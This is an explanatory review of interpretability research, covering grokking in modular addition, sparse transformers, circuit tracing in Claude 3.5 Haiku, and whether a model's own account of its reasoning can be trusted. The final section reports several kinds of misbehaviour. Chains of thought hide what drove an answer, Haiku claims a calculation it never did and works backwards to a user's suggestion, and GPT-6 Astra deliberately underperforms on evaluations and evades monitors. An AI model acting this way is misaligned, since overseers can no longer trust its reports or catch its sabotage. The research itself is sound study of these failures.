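When a network has only one simple task, researchers can try to explain everything it does. The best-known case is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network has one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 weights.

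The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of delayed jump in *Grokking* and gave it that name.

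### Adding by rotation

The network's embedding places each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees:

| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

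sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Going past the top of the circle automatically subtracts 12, so there is no separate step for it.

The network then scores each possible answer, c, by how close its angle is to the combined angle. The score is cos(60° − 30° × c), which is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

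The right answer wins by only 0.13. On a clock with 113 hours, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. A second circle on the 12-hour clock might turn 150 degrees per hour. It also gives 2 o'clock a score of 1, but gives 1 and 3 o'clock −0.87. The two circles together give the right answer 2 and its neighbours 0, and the best wrong answers, 4 and 12, get 1. In general, the logit for c is roughly proportional to

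Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle per hour and the sum runs over the circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as a circle that goes round once in 113 hours.

### How the team checked the algorithm

The first clue came from the embedding, where only six of the 56 possible frequencies, or turning speeds, were present to any real extent. Later parts of the network used five of those six. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but many algorithms could start from circles.

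Nearly all of the weight matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. So the network had already combined the two numbers by that point, as the trigonometric identities require.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with just one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in their activations. Each circle therefore has its own group of neurons.

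The team also tested whether the network uses these patterns by altering its activations and logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing blindly among 113 answers.

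### What happened before the jump

Knowing the final algorithm let the team look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. At first this raised the loss only a little, because the network was relying on memorised answers. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, it raised the loss more and more, although the network's ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was gradually switching to the circles. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised solution faded.

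The team attributes the switch to weight decay, a part of training that constantly pulls weights towards zero and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Their networks never grokked without it or a similar pressure. But the method can't predict a jump, because it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

Grokking isn't limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, controlling the size of the initial weights is enough to produce or eliminate grokking.

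The random starting weights seem to determine which frequencies the network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified network that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights.

### The missing step

Nanda and colleagues described what enters the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a closely related network. The neurons in a group respond to the same wave, each shifted by a different angle φ. Each neuron's contribution is like a thin rectangle under a curve, and adding the rectangles approximates the area:

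∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

Here φ runs over a full circle, θ is the combined angle of a and b, and γ is the angle of the candidate answer. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. No single neuron computes this score, even roughly, but the neurons' errors largely cancel when the shifts are evenly spread.

A table of the MLP's outputs for every input would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining anything. Yip and colleagues therefore tested their explanation more strictly, using the integral to prove a limit on the MLP's error for all inputs without running the MLP on each one. The proof would have failed if the neurons' shifts had been badly spaced, so it checks the explanation against the actual weights.

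### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on a 59-hour clock and found a second algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates.

For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). This point lies halfway between the centre and the edge, at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Both 3 and 9 and 4 and 10 average to the exact centre, although the first pair makes 12 and the second makes 2. The Pizza's logit for c is therefore the Clock's multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b move apart:

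|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Using several circles helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with attention fixed at the same value for every token tended to learn the Pizza. When the team kept only one circle from a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly, so nobody could have told from the answers which method a network had learned.

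A network's logits reveal more than its answers do, but they can still mislead. Yip and colleagues found that the logits of a network thought to use the Pizza algorithm looked more like the Clock's, because extra circles at double the frequency compensated for its weak spots. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left unexplained.

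### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one scheme, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On a 12-hour clock, an hour that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split up exactly like this. But each frequency still raises the scores of a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one whose score is raised by all the frequencies. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and the team's experimental results matched this.

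Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally. They examined hundreds of trained networks and the models Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock networks, the inputs to the MLP neurons formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza networks, rather than the ring the Clock requires.

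This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network start the calculation in the same way, but it doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. With only one circle left, their Pizza network failed on numbers nearly opposite each other on it, while their Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the numbers. To predict the result of that intervention, you need to know which kind of network it is, whether or not the two count as the same algorithm.

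Knowing the algorithm a network uses is not enough to predict the effects of some interventions. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic on a 31-hour clock, using many different training rules. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same wave-based method, but the number of neurons used varied. Standard training effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer. Giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised this to 254 and made the network more robust to random deletion of neurons.

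An explanation of one kind of model may also fail to apply to another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric terms in an image generator trained on modular addition. But Llama, a general language model, uses base-10 addition to answer questions about hours, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).

### Networks built to be readable

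The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that developers can make a network easier to read by changing how they build it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to trace.

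The models were trained on Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model had no good substitute for it.

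One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in an early MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it selects the closing mark. The circuit's parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the explanation is complete for this task but not for everything these parts do.

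Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is too low. The team predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. As with GPT-2's naming circuit, the successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than its small size is.

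Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect.

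A later model by Drori keeps a sparse core but has a dense output stage, which loses less ability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in both sparse models can be understood. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text this changed the predictions. A description passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places described undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 10% in Drori's had descriptions that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description, and the descriptions cover only where a weight matters, not what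 it does.

### What stops this at scale

Researchers have largely explained a clock-arithmetic network with 227,000 weights but not Hilton's algorithmic network with 432, so the number of weights is not the only obstacle. Clock arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because a few formulas that mathematicians already knew describe most of the weights.

Small errors in an explanation also add up. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs about the models' accuracy, and found that the main obstacle was leftover errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation has 100 parts, each off by 1%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total is off by about 10%. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the errors all point the same way and the total is off by 100%. The paper suggests that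 future researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

The work is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be enormous even if the method works well, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. One of their proposals is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception, instead of trying to explain a whole frontier model.

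## How has a large language model been seen to reach particular answers?

Researchers can sometimes trace how a large language model reached one answer, though nobody can yet explain everything such a model does. Anthropic published a method for this, called circuit tracing, in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the answer.

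### From a prompt to a graph

The method starts by replacing the MLPs, whose neurons Anthropic considered too polysemantic to trace, with transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder would not be enough, because it only reconstructs the activations at one place. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a tool for finding circuits.

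Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and sets any other number to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

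Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer of an 18-layer test model produced a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder moved all seven steps to the first layer.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. On the test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half of a set of prompts that excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study by adding an error term to each prediction, equal to the real MLP output minus the prediction. The corrected replacement reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder's features are right,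 because error terms would produce the same match with a useless set of features.

The researchers also fix the attention patterns, meaning the shares that each head gives to earlier tokens, and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature's contribution is its activation times a weight. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives:

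| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error term | | −0.1 |

The total is 2.5, so the feature is active. Removing "Dallas" would leave 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off completely. An arrow of 2.0 in the graph therefore shows how much its source contributes, but removing that source can have a larger effect.

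Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the inputs to each node and turns them into shares that add up to 1. Here "Dallas" has a share of 2.0 / 2.7, or 0.74. If "Texas" has a share of 0.5 in the answer, the path through it gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37. The program adds up all such paths to get each node's total influence, then drops the nodes with the least. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

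A person then labels the remaining features, usually by reading texts that activate them, and groups those with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features that respond to different uses of the word "digital" have the same role if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change groups of features in the original and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They usually push a group's activity below zero, which is a stronger change than switching it off. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, because their technique guarantees some of the agreement among internal features.

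### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out "Texas" on the way or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then activated "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".

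Inhibiting the "Dallas" features in Haiku weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led Haiku to give an answer that was not a capital.

The team also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that weren't US states required a stronger intervention.

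These results support a simple mental model in which Haiku first finds the state, then the state's capital. This mental model is incomplete, because the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip "Texas", but those connections are more doubtful than the path through "Texas". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy logical network whose workings were known. The transcoders sometimes rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the penalty for using many features encouraged this. This bias would hide a real "Texas" step rather than create a false one. The swap to California also supports the "Texas" step, because it was made in Haiku itself.

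However, one graph provides little evidence about how a model answers other questions. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general. Better evidence that models often use these two steps comes from later studies of other models and from the work described earlier that swapped unspoken steps in newer Claude models.

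### A rhyme chosen in advance

The team gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected Haiku to select a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since a language model writes one token at a time.

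When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

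To see whether this worked in other poems, the team tested a random sample of 25, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One poem began, "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", and Haiku had originally rhymed this with "all". With "green" added, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which broke the rhyme. With "rabbit" added, it ended the line with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

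Someone with this mental model would expect Haiku to have candidate endings by the line break and to write towards one of them. This model is more useful than "it predicts the next word" because it implies that one change at the line break can alter the whole line. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned. The 25-poem experiment can't settle which, because it shows only that Haiku can write towards a word it is given, not that it had already chosen one.

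### Answering or declining

Haiku replies with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked in a chat which sport he plays. When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it completes the sentence with a made-up answer, "pickleball". The team wanted to know what stops it from guessing in a chat.

The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that received input from features active in almost any chat, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal, also seem to be active by default for names. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

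Switching on the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The mechanism also helps explain a real mistake. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several of the features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline. They were inactive for Batson, and switching them on made Haiku invent a paper.

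In the resulting mental model, Haiku declines unless something in the question seems familiar. This predicts errors when a familiar name suppresses the refusal but Haiku lacks the requested fact. The same features mattered for athletes and researchers, so the mechanism is not confined to one prompt. But the team tested only a few names, and contrary to this model, switching on "unknown name" for Jordan did not make Haiku decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

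An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt could easily omit this mechanism, because it shows only active features and what matters here is that "can't answer" stays inactive. The researchers found it by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases, which come from that quarter, as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, not as a fair sample of how Haiku works. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

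Some of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that Haiku attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph likewise shows that Haiku chose B because that letter was beside the correct answer, but not the more interesting step of how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

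In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. Attention matches queries with keys, so the explanation has to score pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Error terms can also block an explanation, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

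The features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model is doing much the same thing, which makes it hard to tell how far a mechanism generalises. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen add that transcoders can "shatter" curved structures, such as the helix that models may use for numbers, into many separate features.

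The graph's arrows are a fair but imperfect guide to what happens in the original model. In the 18-layer model's graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature (1 would be perfect agreement). When the team made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew with each further layer. For the case studies, the researchers typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes a predicted change easier to find than if they had to choose the layer in advance.

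### Open models and neuron graphs

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. The free library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays the graphs and lets users test them by changing features. Neuronpedia's website offers the same kind of tracing, and its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. The groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though the small models they used tended to have less interesting mechanisms.

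Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and every transcoder reproduces the model with some error. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by building graphs directly from MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because they used the MLP's output, after the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the activations before that matrix were about 100 times smaller.

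On the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched Anthropic's categories for a different model. Turning the groups up or down changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made it name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most of the answers from the capital to the state.

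This is good evidence that the two-step account isn't a product of Anthropic's transcoder. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because people who knew what to look for chose the 23 neurons, and 234 others remained. The neuron graphs also treat attention as fixed, so, like Anthropic's original method, they don't explain it.

### Automatic descriptions

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so studying thousands of answers by hand is impractical. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for neuron graphs. For each neuron, the system records which input tokens activated it and which possible next tokens it made more or less likely. It groups neurons with similar records, and a language model writes several descriptions of each group. Another model then predicts the records from each description, and the system keeps the description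 that gives the best predictions.

On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that ADAG labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when switched off alone.

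The system also helped investigate a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. In the prompt, the user complains of "ridiculous" advice and says there is no time to check. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 replies. Silencing 13 neurons that responded to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Across 150 rewordings of the prompt, harmful advice was also more common when the "ridiculous" group had more influence (a correlation of 0.71). This analysis goes further than the usual attribution graph because it links a mechanism to behaviour on many prompts. The labels given to neuron groups still need checking, since one group labelled "urgent medication reminders" seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general.

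Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach on Gemma 2 2B. They gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features in a graph, along with the prompt and Gemma's likeliest answers, and asked it to form the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. Both studies compared the results with human annotation:

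| Test of the annotations | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG: predict which input tokens drive a group (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ADAG: predict which outputs a group favours (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Patel and colleagues: find the group's member among ten features | 66.6% | 80.8–83.1% |
| Patel and colleagues: find the five texts out of ten that activate the group | 81.8% | 81.7–82.1% |

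Guessing would score 10% on the third test and 50% on the fourth. The automatic annotations did about as well as the human ones or better, but the comparisons favour them somewhat. ADAG kept the best of 20 machine-written descriptions for each group, and language models judged the results in both studies. ADAG's comparison also covered only eight groups from one circuit. These tests measure whether a description fits its group, not whether the groups together explain the answer. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

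The researchers also used the system to search for mechanisms nobody had asked about. It annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, another model picked ten for people to review, and two of those proved interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning, as in the rhyming couplet, but the researchers didn't test it with an intervention.

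Their largest test again used two-step questions, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. The system found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. GPT-5 mini could have inferred what to look for from the prompt, so the team also changed the groups inside Gemma. Suppressing them tended to make the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. Finding "Texas" in a graph is therefore not enough to predict that the model will output "Austin".

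## Can the model's own account of its decision be trusted?

Asking a language model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing the answer through the model's features. Anthropic's researchers did both after Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the attribution graph showed a different method.

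Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

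The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku also uses it on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959 (the year before the journal began). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

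Carrying the one is a correct method, so Haiku's explanation predicts the right answer to any sum. But it fails as a mental model once someone changes the network. The traced mechanism implies that silencing the last-digit path would still leave an answer somewhere near 92. If Haiku really carried the one, silencing that path would also remove the carry, and the tens digit would fall to 8.

The researchers point out that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent separately produced the features that do the addition. Haiku's explanation can therefore differ from how it adds, even if it isn't hiding anything.

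Haiku gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer. A report about an internal state, such as "I am thinking about bread", is a claim about the model's activations. Researchers can test this kind of report by setting the activations themselves and checking whether the report matches. Evidence that one of these kinds of account is reliable is little evidence that the others are.

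### Reasoning written before the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a chain of thought can leave out what led the model to its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the examples so that the right answer was always A. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Biases like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers. The team read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

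Neither model had special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that had in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark from the user or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the prompt presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

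These experiments measure omissions. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything down, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the suggestion may still contain steps that matter. But models mention the suggestion so rarely that when a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, a reader can't take that as evidence that the factor had no influence.

Tracing has also shown Haiku describing steps that it didn't carry out. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as its text suggested.

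In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.76, so a reader who checked only whether the number was plausible would probably have accepted 0.8.

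The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it always got 8 for the root of 64, despite some second-guessing. Anyone can run this test without access to the weights, but they have to suspect first that the suggestion matters. The researchers started with a clear guess about each prompt, which someone investigating an unexpected decision may not have.

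### When the model needs to write

Defenders of chain of thought reply that hints are too easy to use. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. If a task is too hard for the model to do silently, it has to write down the intermediate results, where a reader can find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made hints that took several steps to use and found that models almost always wrote those steps down.

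This reply suggests a simple check, which is to ask the model the same questions without letting it write out its reasoning. If accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, the model needed the writing for most of its right answers. Such a fall makes it unlikely that the chain of thought contributed nothing, but it doesn't prove that every written step mattered. If accuracy stays at 90%, the writing may have contributed nothing.

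The result will change as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A problem that last year's model could solve only by writing out its reasoning may no longer require it, so researchers need to repeat the check for each new model.

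OpenAI found a related change in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks too. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, as one would expect from Emmons and colleagues' argument.

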